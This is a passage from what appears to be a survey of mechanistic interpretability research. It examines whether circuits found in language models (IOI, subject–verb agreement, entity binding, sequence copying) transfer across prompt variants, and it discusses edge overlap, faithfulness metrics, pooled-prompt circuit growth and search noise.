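Even in these seven pairs, the transferred circuits keep much of the model's behaviour. Their 14 scores run from 0.39 to 0.96, and three are above 0.90. By contrast, Llama's addition circuit scores −0.17 on entity binding. We would expect partial scores if the model uses many of the old edges on the new prompts but also needs some others. But Rai and colleagues did not restore edges or ablate the old circuit on the new prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the circuit grew or failed outright.

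### Retrieving an object from a list

The position experiment in entity binding shows in the most detail how transfer fails. Every prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which object the question is about. The table gives faithfulness in Qwen for three choices of circuit.

| The prompt asks about object | That position's own circuit | First-position circuit | Eighth-position circuit |
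|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

On questions about the eighth object, the first-position circuit scores 0.27, while the eighth-position circuit scores 0.93. (Rai and colleagues say the first-position circuit falls from 0.93, but their full results give it 0.80 on its own prompts.) The eighth-position circuit passes easily on questions about the first object, scoring 1.22. So transfer between these two positions fails in only one direction, even though the pair has one of the largest shortfalls in the experiment.

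The first-position circuit performs only slightly worse as the target moves from the second object to the seventh, then much worse at the eighth. Circuits from the second to the sixth positions also do badly at the eighth, scoring between 0.29 and 0.63, while the seventh-position circuit scores 0.82. The model may treat the last object differently because it comes right before the question. In Llama, the circuits for the first and last positions each fail at the other position.

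Edge overlap changes more gradually. In Qwen, the Jaccard overlap is 0.60–0.76 between neighbouring positions and 0.41 between the first and eighth. When Rai and colleagues clustered the prompts by their individual attribution scores, without using the position labels, questions about the first and last objects mostly formed their own clusters, while those about the six middle positions were mixed. This suggests that the model treats both ends of the list differently from the middle, although the faithfulness scores change sharply only at the far end.

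Across all 136 pairs, overlap is a poor predictor of transfer. The median overlap is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways. In Llama, the circuits for adding two and three numbers have an overlap of only 0.36, yet each scores at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. Two searches on separate halves of one variant's prompts find circuits with an overlap of only 0.58, so much of the difference between circuits could come from the search.

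### Two groups of agreement circuits

Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division in subject–verb agreement, the task of continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. They used fifteen sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. They searched for a separate circuit on each of 1,000 prompts instead of averaging over a dataset, then compared all the circuits with one another.

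For the search, they developed a variant of EAP-IG called conductance-based EAP (CEAP). EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a component's output. This works well if the output changes at a steady rate, but often it doesn't. CEAP instead multiplies the gradient at each step from the corrupted input to the clean one by the change in output on that step:

score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (output at step k + 1 − output at step k)

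In the earlier made-up example, a component's output goes from 0 to 3, and the metric rises with it up to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the output goes from 0 to 1 over the first nine tenths of the path and from 1 to 3 over the last tenth. The gradient is 1 for the first nine tenths and 0 after that, so its average is 0.9, and EAP-IG gives the component a score of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. CEAP gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1, which is the true effect of patching the component.

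Wu and colleagues prove that if several components simply add their effects together, CEAP always ranks them in the order of those effects, while EAP-IG may not. They also drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same data and searched for circuits on each. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much from sample to sample as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful.

In GPT-2 small, the agreement circuits fell into two clearly separate groups, depending on the template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Search noise can't easily explain this, because it would have lowered the overlap within each group too. Wu and colleagues also report template-dependent circuits for IOI and greater-than, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

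One possible reason for the split is the position of the noun that the verb agrees with. In six of the fifteen frames, that noun is the last word of the prompt. After "The farmers that the pilot", for example, the next verb should be singular because of "pilot", so the model already has the noun it needs at the position where it predicts the verb. In the other nine frames, more words follow the noun, as in "The keys on the cabinet", and an attention head has to bring the information forward. The two cases plausibly need different edges, though this difference may not be what separates the two groups.

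Wu and colleagues argue from these results that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", since people can phrase a task in an unlimited number of ways. They also see a danger in trying to control a model by intervening on a circuit. In one example, patching a circuit into a different sentence should have made the model favour plural verbs, but it favoured singular ones.

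The warning about interventions is well supported, but the evidence for the broader conclusion is weaker. In GPT-2 small, thirty templates produced only two main groups. If new templates usually fall into an existing group, a few circuits could cover the task, however many phrasings exist. The broader conclusion would need evidence that the number of groups keeps rising as researchers add templates, and the agreement result doesn't provide that evidence.

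Wu and colleagues also tested whether training a model so that most of its weights are zero would make it use one circuit for every template. Other researchers had trained small code-writing models this way and found that they have smaller task circuits, possibly because the pressure to use few weights forces templates to share a circuit. Wu and colleagues tested these models on two coding tasks: closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. The models still used different circuits for different templates.

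Overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between the circuits for the two different tasks, which reached about the same level as the overlap between templates of the quotation task. The sparser models may therefore reuse the same components for unrelated purposes, without having learned a more general algorithm. Overlap might also rise simply because a sparser network has fewer working connections available to form circuits. Wu and colleagues leave the cause open, but the test doesn't clearly show that sparsity solves the problem.

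Faithfulness scores for single prompts can be misleading. On one agreement prompt, the circuit's score differed from the ideal value of 1 by about 20, although most prompts from the same template did well. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme scores usually occur when the full model's preference barely differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, which makes the denominator of f tiny. The gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's tended to be smaller on those prompts. A tiny denominator can't explain the IOI failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because they measured KL divergence, which has no such denominator.

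### A small agreement circuit that carries over

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging result on the same task in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They used 400 pairs of sentences like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors" to assemble a circuit of 18 individual neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

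Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. The head, in layer 13, carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb. There, three neurons promote the correct verb form and five oppose it.

To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues ran the model on one sentence of a pair but gave the circuit's parts their values from the other sentence, leaving the rest of the model to run normally. They define sufficiency as the resulting shift in the model's verb preference divided by the shift from changing the subject itself. On the original template, the log of the probability ratio between the two verb forms averages +3.48 for one sentence and −3.48 for the other. Swapping the circuit's values moves it from +3.48 to −2.29, so the sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

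They then applied the same circuit to other sentences without a new search.

| Sentences | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| Clause after the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 78% |
| Longer phrase | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
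| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The circuit also works with 13 new subject nouns (82%) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%). The model depends heavily on this circuit. When Yao and colleagues replaced the circuit's values with averages, the preference for the correct verb fell by 67–86% on the four main templates and by 73% on the Wikipedia sentences.

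The adverb is an exception. When the circuit's values were swapped, the model still preferred the original verb form on average. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons next to the output work only when the prediction directly follows a noun phrase. If so, the model might still use the earlier part of the circuit after "often", but use different neurons to turn its signal into a verb. They suggest searching for such neurons but did not do so.

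Yao and colleagues also took the circuit's values from a sentence in one template and inserted them into a sentence in another. Values from the three longer templates worked well in prompts from the simplest template, such as "The guard", with sufficiencies of 85–93%. Values from these short prompts worked poorly in the longer templates, with sufficiencies of only 53–59%. In the short prompts, the subject is also the last word, so the neurons that read the noun and those that choose the verb all act at the same position.

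The Wikipedia sentences are a less demanding test than they may seem. All 80 begin with "The", and most continue with a noun and a prepositional phrase, much like the original template. None are questions or have pronoun subjects. The results on these sentences show that the circuit handles real vocabulary and phrases of varying length.

### Why the two agreement results differ

The two studies used different models, which alone could matter a great deal. Yao and colleagues tracked Pythia-1B through training and found that it learned agreement within the first 2% of steps. At that point, they needed an estimated 555 subject neurons to account for half of the effect. By the end of training they needed about 31, and a different attention head had become the most important. In ten separately trained copies of the smaller Pythia-410M, the number needed at the end of training ranged from 6 to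 255. The run with 255 had been disrupted late in training, but the undisrupted runs still ranged from 6 to 58. A compact agreement circuit in one model is therefore weak evidence about another model. Yao and colleagues tested generalisation across sentences only in Pythia-1B.

In Yao and colleagues' templates, the verb always agrees with the first noun, while Wu and colleagues' frames also include verbs that agree with a later noun and second verbs that follow "and". Wu and colleagues' data could therefore reveal divisions that Yao and colleagues didn't test for. The weak transfer from "The guard" hints that such a division exists in Pythia-1B too.

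A more basic difference is that Wu and colleagues mainly compared lists of edges, while Yao and colleagues tested how a fixed set of neurons and one head affected the answer. The addition circuits in Llama show that circuits can have quite different edges and still work on each other's prompts. Near-zero overlap is well below the lowest overlap between variants in Rai and colleagues' data, 0.30, but it still doesn't measure transfer.

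Their measure, sufficiency, is also easier to satisfy than faithfulness because it leaves the rest of the model running, whereas a faithful circuit has to produce the behaviour alone. If a new sentence requires an extra head to identify the subject, that head still runs, so sufficiency can stay high even though a complete circuit would have to include it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit is not the whole agreement mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal, and the researchers left out the first layer's MLP block because the model breaks down without it.

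Both results could therefore be right. A model might send grammatical number through the same few neurons in many sentences, while the edges that carry that signal into and out of those neurons vary with the frame. Researchers could check this by trying Yao and colleagues' swaps in Pythia-1B on prompts such as "The farmers that the pilot", and by searching GPT-2 small for a similarly small set of neurons that works across both of Wu and colleagues' groups.

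## How much does a circuit grow when different kinds of prompt are pooled?

When a circuit fails on some variants of a task, researchers can pool the variants and search for a new circuit. The increase in size depends on how many edges the variants share and on whether later variants use edges already added for earlier ones.

### The arithmetic of growth

The formulas below are a simplified calculation, not a published result. Suppose a dataset pools k kinds of prompt, and the model needs m edges for each kind. Of those, c edges are common to all the kinds, and no other edge serves more than one kind. The pooled circuit then needs

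size = c + k(m − c)

If 10 kinds of prompt each need a circuit of 100 edges, and all 10 circuits have 80 edges in common, the pooled circuit needs 280 edges, assuming each remaining edge is used by only one kind. With only 20 edges in common, it needs 820.

For two circuits of equal size, the Jaccard overlap J gives the size of their union:

union = 2m / (1 + J)

Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.45 between the circuits for pairs of variants that failed to transfer in both directions. At that overlap, the union of the two circuits has 38% more edges than either one. But they also found an overlap of only 0.58 between two searches on a single variant, which makes the union 27% larger even though the prompts are no more varied.

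*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives an extreme example of growth caused by the search alone. Repeated searches on the same IOI task with the DiscoGP method each returned a circuit with less than 3.5% of the model's edges. Together these circuits contained 6,560 different edges, but only 20 appeared in all of them. Combining separately discovered circuits can greatly overstate how many edges the model needs, because several different sets of edges may each be enough to do the task.

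Sometimes a new kind of prompt needs no new edges. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols and found a circuit for each. The circuits for repeating a string, doubling its last symbol, and swapping its first and last symbols also worked well for plain copying. Adding copying to a dataset that already contained one of these three operations would probably not make the circuit much larger.

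Under the first formula, growth never levels off, because each new kind of prompt adds m − c edges. Growth levels off if later kinds reuse edges from earlier ones. Suppose every kind needs the same 20 edges plus 80 drawn at random from a pool of 200. Each kind has a 0.6 chance of leaving out any given edge in the pool, so the expected size of the pooled circuit for k kinds is 20 + 200 × (1 − 0.6^k). The circuit can't exceed 220 edges, however many kinds are added.

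Comparing circuits two at a time can't distinguish these cases, because the circuits for two kinds of prompt share 52 edges on average in both columns of the table.

| Kinds pooled | 52 edges common to all kinds, 48 unique to each | 20 edges common to all kinds, 80 from a pool of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 148 | 148 |
| 5 | 292 | 204 |
| 10 | 532 | 219 |

The pairwise overlap is 0.35 in both cases, but pooling ten kinds of prompt makes one circuit more than twice the size of the other. Researchers would have to pool at least three kinds to see whether growth is levelling off. Growth would also level off if new templates kept falling into existing groups, like the two groups of agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

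### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues pooled prompts that they expected the model to process differently. They took one version each of IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion, and built datasets of 600 prompts, half from one task and half from another. They kept the top 5% of edges, as in their transfer tests, and measured faithfulness on each task separately.

These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

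| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the pooled circuit does at least as well as each of them on the prompts for its own task. Of the pooled circuit's edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. The pooled circuit is therefore mostly a combination of parts of the two circuits, rather than a new mechanism that handles both tasks.

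High faithfulness on a broad dataset doesn't show that the model uses one mechanism, because a circuit with two sets of edges, each needed for half the prompts, can score just as well.

The other mixtures gave similar results. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every pooled circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than the fully ablated model, but the pooled circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Direct activation patching on the same two tasks showed the same pattern.

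The edge percentages also suggest that the 5% limit was generous. All the circuits have the same number of edges, so the pooled circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% plus 15%), yet it is equally faithful on addition. More than half of the addition circuit's edges therefore seem unnecessary, at least when the entity-binding edges are present. This is probably how a pooled circuit of the same size could handle both tasks, when the union of the two single-task circuits could be as much as 72% larger.

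In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pooling lowered faithfulness on sequence completion from 0.62 to 0.46 when half the prompts came from IOI, and to 0.50 when half came from entity binding. We expect larger drops with a smaller budget.

A search can also produce a pooled circuit that performs much better on one task than the other. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP, Llama's pooled circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. They describe the circuit as effectively choosing one task. However, 73% of its edges belong to the entity-binding circuit and only 51% to the addition circuit (some belong to both). The pooled circuit probably lacks a few edges that entity binding needs, so the share of edges from each task is a poor guide to how well the circuit performs that task.

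### What averaging does to rare prompts

A search that averages scores handles half-and-half mixtures more easily than mixtures in which one kind of prompt is rare. If an edge has an effect of size a on a fraction p of the prompts and no effect on the others, its average score is p × a. It ranks above an edge with effect b on every prompt only if p × a > b. An edge that matters on one prompt in a hundred must therefore have an effect on that prompt more than 100 times as large as b.

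Rai and colleagues also varied each task's share of the pooled prompts in steps of 10%. In Llama, the pooled circuit scored close to each task's dedicated circuit across the whole range, so a task seems to need only a small share of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, IOI needed a larger share. The pooled circuit reached 88% of the dedicated circuit's score when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%. They tested no share between zero and 10%, where the pooled circuit should do worst on the task with fewer prompts.

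Faithfulness on the pooled prompts may not reveal the loss. Write p for the share of prompts of each kind, f for the circuit's faithfulness on that kind, and g for the gap between the full and fully ablated models' scores on it. It follows from the definition of faithfulness that

pooled f = Σ (p × g × f) / Σ (p × g)

If the gaps are equal, a circuit that scores 0.95 on nine tenths of the prompts and 0 on the rest has a pooled faithfulness of 0.855, so it passes a target of 85% despite explaining nothing about one prompt in ten. Prompts where the model has only a weak preference count for even less because their gaps are small.

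Reporting results separately for each kind of prompt would show this. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends separating results for prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong, and reporting them for a range of circuit sizes.

Finding circuits from single prompts, without averaging, also causes problems. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) searched for circuits of 1,000 edges on IOI in GPT-2 small. Circuits from single prompts recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while one circuit from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its performance across the dataset. They attribute the difference partly to noise in the gradients, which can give an edge a high score on a prompt where it hardly matters. Averaging scores over many prompts reduces this noise, but it also lowers the scores of edges that matter only on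 rare prompts.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a method for reducing noise that computes EAP-IG scores on several subsets of the data and discards edges whose scores have unstable signs. An unstable sign may well be noise, but if an edge helps on one kind of prompt and hurts on another, the sign of its average score can also change with the mix of prompts in each subset. The filter could therefore remove an edge that matters on every prompt.

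### Measuring size at a fixed level of faithfulness

The mixture experiments measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit with 5% of the edges can reproduce, not how many edges the pooled prompts need. To measure that, researchers would have to set a target for faithfulness, add kinds of prompt one at a time, and at each step find the smallest circuit that meets the target. There appear to be no published results of exactly this kind, and few similar ones.

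In one of the closest cases, Nainani and colleagues' IOI circuits grew by only ten edges with each extra mention of the receiver's name, but the larger circuits recovered a smaller share of the model's logit difference. Keeping that share constant might have taken more edges.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the faithfulness target fixed at 0.85. It compares circuits found on each model's own dataset with those found on a smaller dataset of 3,076 examples shared by all four models. The ranking of edges stayed mostly the same. But the smaller dataset came from stricter filtering and was not designed to contain fewer kinds of prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of prompt variety.

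Circuit size can depend heavily on the faithfulness target, so a study that pools different kinds of prompt could find slow or rapid growth depending on the target it sets. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares circuit sizes on IOI in a standard model and in one with adversarial training, which is meant to make a model more robust. At 85% faithfulness, the two models needed equally large circuits. At 90%, the standard model needed 4,000 edges and the robust model 1,000. Raising the target to 95% quadrupled the standard model's circuit to 16,000 edges and doubled the robust model's to 2,000. These numbers are approximate because the study tested only certain circuit sizes.

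Choosing the first size that meets the target is also risky, because faithfulness can get worse as a circuit grows. For one agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges whose score was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but some larger circuits for the same prompt missed it by around 80. To reduce this noise, they suggest judging each size by the worst score at that size or any larger one. Averages over many prompts should be steadier, but the same precaution would make growth curves easier to trust.

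A weak search can also make the required circuit look larger than it is. Wu and Barez ran EAP-IG on single astronomy questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The circuits it found did better than randomly chosen edges only when they included about 100,000 edges, or 26% of the model's edges. Wu and Barez noticed that a search on a paraphrase can succeed where a search on the original question fails, so they developed a method that samples several candidate circuits and keeps the best. With this method, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered an average of about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question. If a pooled circuit is very large, researchers should therefore try a better search before concluding that the model needs all those edges.

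### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), which looks for several circuits in a dataset instead of one. It divides the prompts into groups that seem to rely on similar computations, then runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. Franco and colleagues had already grouped circuits for single IOI prompts, whereas DCD groups the prompts first and then averages scores within each group.

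The tested version, DCD-Cluster, first computes an attribution score for every edge on every prompt. For each prompt, it finds the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score, and records only which edges are in that set. It compresses this record into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data that vary together. K-means clustering then groups prompts with similar numbers. DCD-Cluster doesn't use any information about which task or variant a prompt comes from.

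On datasets that mixed several tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task in all three models. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the IOI groups did well on IOI and scored near zero on most sequence-completion prompts, and the reverse was true for circuits from the sequence-completion groups. When Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random, each group contained both tasks and its circuit worked on both. The separation therefore comes from how the prompts were grouped, not just from having several circuits.

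The number of groups could exaggerate the number of mechanisms, because prompts with different attribution scores don't always need separate circuits. DCD-Cluster divided the prompts for GPT-2 small's two tasks into seven groups. In Llama, it separated addition with two numbers, addition with three numbers and addition questions in English, even though circuits for these variants work on each other's prompts.

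Within a single task, DCD-Cluster did best on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. It put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with an expected 50% under random assignment. For four of the seven pairs, the circuits from different groups clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random splits produced a visible boundary for two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random splits.

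For mixtures of different tasks, DCD-Cluster chose the number of groups with a statistical rule that compares the clusters with those found in random data. Within a single task, that rule produced far too many groups, typically ten when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of groups to the number of variants, which a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know.

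The groups are treated as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be checked by testing each group's circuit on the other prompts. Their quality is limited by the attribution scores and clustering choices used to form them. It is also unclear how to assign a new prompt to a group, or what to do with a group that has no obvious description.

In principle, grouping prompts should help most with rare ones, because their scores would no longer be averaged with those of all the other prompts. But Rai and colleagues sampled evenly across the variants in each mixture, so their results don't show whether DCD-Cluster would find a mechanism that the model uses on only one prompt in a hundred.

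## When two circuits differ, do the mechanisms differ too?

Llama's addition circuits suggest that two circuits can have different edges but the same mechanism. Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers who use circuits to compare mechanisms should measure faithfulness rather than overlap. They based this on running several search methods on the same prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead ran one search method on different prompts, designed to keep the task the same.

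### One copying rule, 75 circuits

In the Literal Sequence Copying task, each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target, because it followed those five words earlier. The meanings of the words don't matter, so one rule gives the answer on every prompt.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. They counted how often each word occurs in the Pythia models' training text and built four bands of 703 words each, matched for word length and ranging from fairly rare to very common. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they generated three separate datasets and ran ACDC on each, which gave 75 circuits.

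The circuits looked specialised for different bands. In the four larger models, circuits for the rarest band were bigger than those for the most common one (in Pythia-1.4B, 3.2% of edges compared with 2.5%). In every model, circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band (points) | Accuracy gain on other bands (points) |
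|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The last two columns show whether the differences affect performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band. The gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the band the edges came from, while the same number of random edges added only 1–3 points. Edges that did something only rare words need should have helped little with common words. They call this pattern phantom specialization: the circuits look specialised, but their differences don't correspond to differences in what they compute.

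The test may be less selective than they describe. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and report that such edges add almost nothing to the more widely shared ones. But in all five models, the gains in the table match the entire difference in accuracy between the shared edges and the full circuits. They therefore seem to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including some that several bands share. If so, the test mainly shows that a whole circuit works nearly as well on other bands as on its own. In Pythia-1.4B, average accuracy is 86% on other bands and 88% on the circuit's own band.

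Circuits found on rarer words work better on common words than the reverse, which these averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer ones. The full model gets at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band. The other models have smaller gaps in the same direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. Even so, a circuit found on common words can lack edges that help with rare words, so the individual circuits are not fully interchangeable.

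Combining the circuits gives better evidence for a shared mechanism. The edges found in all five conditions do much worse alone than the full circuits, keeping only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. In the four larger models, adding the edges found in three or four conditions closes at least 99% of this accuracy gap. Keeping only the edges that every search finds is therefore a poor way to isolate a mechanism, because each search can leave out a different useful edge.

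### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

A test that finds no specialisation is informative only if it can detect specialisation where it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two known routes to the answer. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers had the opposite effect.

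They ran the same search and comparisons on these six models. Circuits for the same route overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different routes by 0.21. Edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least when one relies mostly on attention heads and the other mostly on MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model could share most of their components, which would make them much harder to tell apart.

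Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the bands use interchangeable internal states. They took the residual stream vector at the last position of one prompt, inserted it at the same position in another, and checked whether the model now predicted the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pairing of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands were within 0.4 percentage points of those for swaps within a band.

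This evidence is weaker than it sounds because in three of the five models, the swap worked best at the last layer, where the vector already holds the answer in nearly finished form. A successful swap there shows that the bands encode the answer in the same way, but it reveals little about how the model arrived at it.

A replication on subject–verb agreement produced another 75 circuits. The prompts put a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the choice of "is" or "are". On the three bands that could be matched for word length, circuits did at most 1.9 points better on their own band than on the others, a difference that was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. Edges found in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger this time, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed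 in four of the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the swaps of internal states on this task.

They state several limits. The copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if the advantage was at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so the test could not detect two bands using the same edge at different positions. They also did not look for specialisation among the features inside a component, meaning the separate pieces of information that its output carries.

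A small own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points did appear in the copying task. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it an artefact because it disappeared when they replaced the ablated values with zeros. However, the larger models could barely do the task with zeros, so little advantage could have shown up. With average values instead, the advantage rose to about 5–7 points in the three largest models, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. A small real difference between the bands remains possible.

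They did find one clear effect of frequency. When they applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after each layer, the prediction settled 61–72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78–90% for rare ones. They don't know why it settles later for rare words. The model can therefore process two kinds of prompt differently even when their circuits transfer.

### Why one mechanism yields several circuits

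Redundancy is part of the explanation. Suppose two heads copy the target to the output, and either one is enough for the right answer. ACDC tests the first head's edge and deletes it because the model still gives the right answer without it. When ACDC then tests the second head's edge, nothing else supplies the answer, so it keeps that edge. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first head's edge and deleted the second's.

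ACDC tests edges in a fixed order, but small changes in the data can still change which edges it keeps. An edge may fall just below the deletion threshold on one set of prompts and just above it on another, and each deletion affects all later measurements. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that band-specific edges tend to be marginal in this way. When they ranked edges with EAP-IG instead, 59–84% of the band-specific edges ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size.

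Even new prompts from the same band changed the circuit substantially. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet each circuit was about as accurate on another dataset from its band as on its own.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much edge scores vary. They used direct activation patching on individual prompts in GPT-2 small, so the scores contain no gradient error. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was still often about half its mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is enough to change the order of edges near the cut-off.

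They also resampled whole datasets, drawing prompts with replacement and repeating the search 100 times. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits with 28 and 10 edges that shared only three. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

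More data would reduce the sampling noise, but there may be no single right circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit, a problem called non-identifiability. According to the later variance study, unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the instability may come from limited data and approximate scores.

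Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that different circuits are versions of one mechanism. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which returned a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 0.04. Mahale argues that if the circuits were interchangeable, they should be right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed little more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

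Much of this result comes from circuits that barely work. Some had only ten edges, and accuracy at the least accurate size was 51%, close to chance for a choice between two names. We shouldn't expect two circuits this inaccurate to fail on the same prompts. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so the better circuits also made largely unrelated mistakes.

Mahale's point about chance agreement also weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' checks. In the four larger models, pairs of their copying circuits agreed, meaning both were right or both were wrong, on 78–93% of prompts. Circuits with the average accuracies they report, 88–96%, would agree on about 79–92% of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. The more useful result is that circuits from different frequency bands agreed at least as often as circuits from the same band, so frequency did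 not add to the disagreement.

### What the evaluation leaves running

Whether a circuit appears to transfer also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Suppose a head has edges to 40 later components, and only one of those edges is in the circuit. An edge-level evaluation ablates the other 39. A source-level evaluation keeps all 40, because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any of them is in the circuit.

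Bayat Makou and colleagues used both methods on the edges found in all five conditions of the copying task. In Pythia-1.4B, these edges alone gave an accuracy of 12%, while the source-level evaluation gave about 97%, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. These edges are a deliberately incomplete circuit, so the source-level evaluation inflates their accuracy much more than it could for a full circuit that already scores 88%. But a transfer test has to detect incomplete circuits. If a circuit lacks edges that a new template requires, and those edges start at components already in the circuit, a source-level evaluation restores them and the transfer appears to succeed.

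Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any ablation:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- at which token positions to do so
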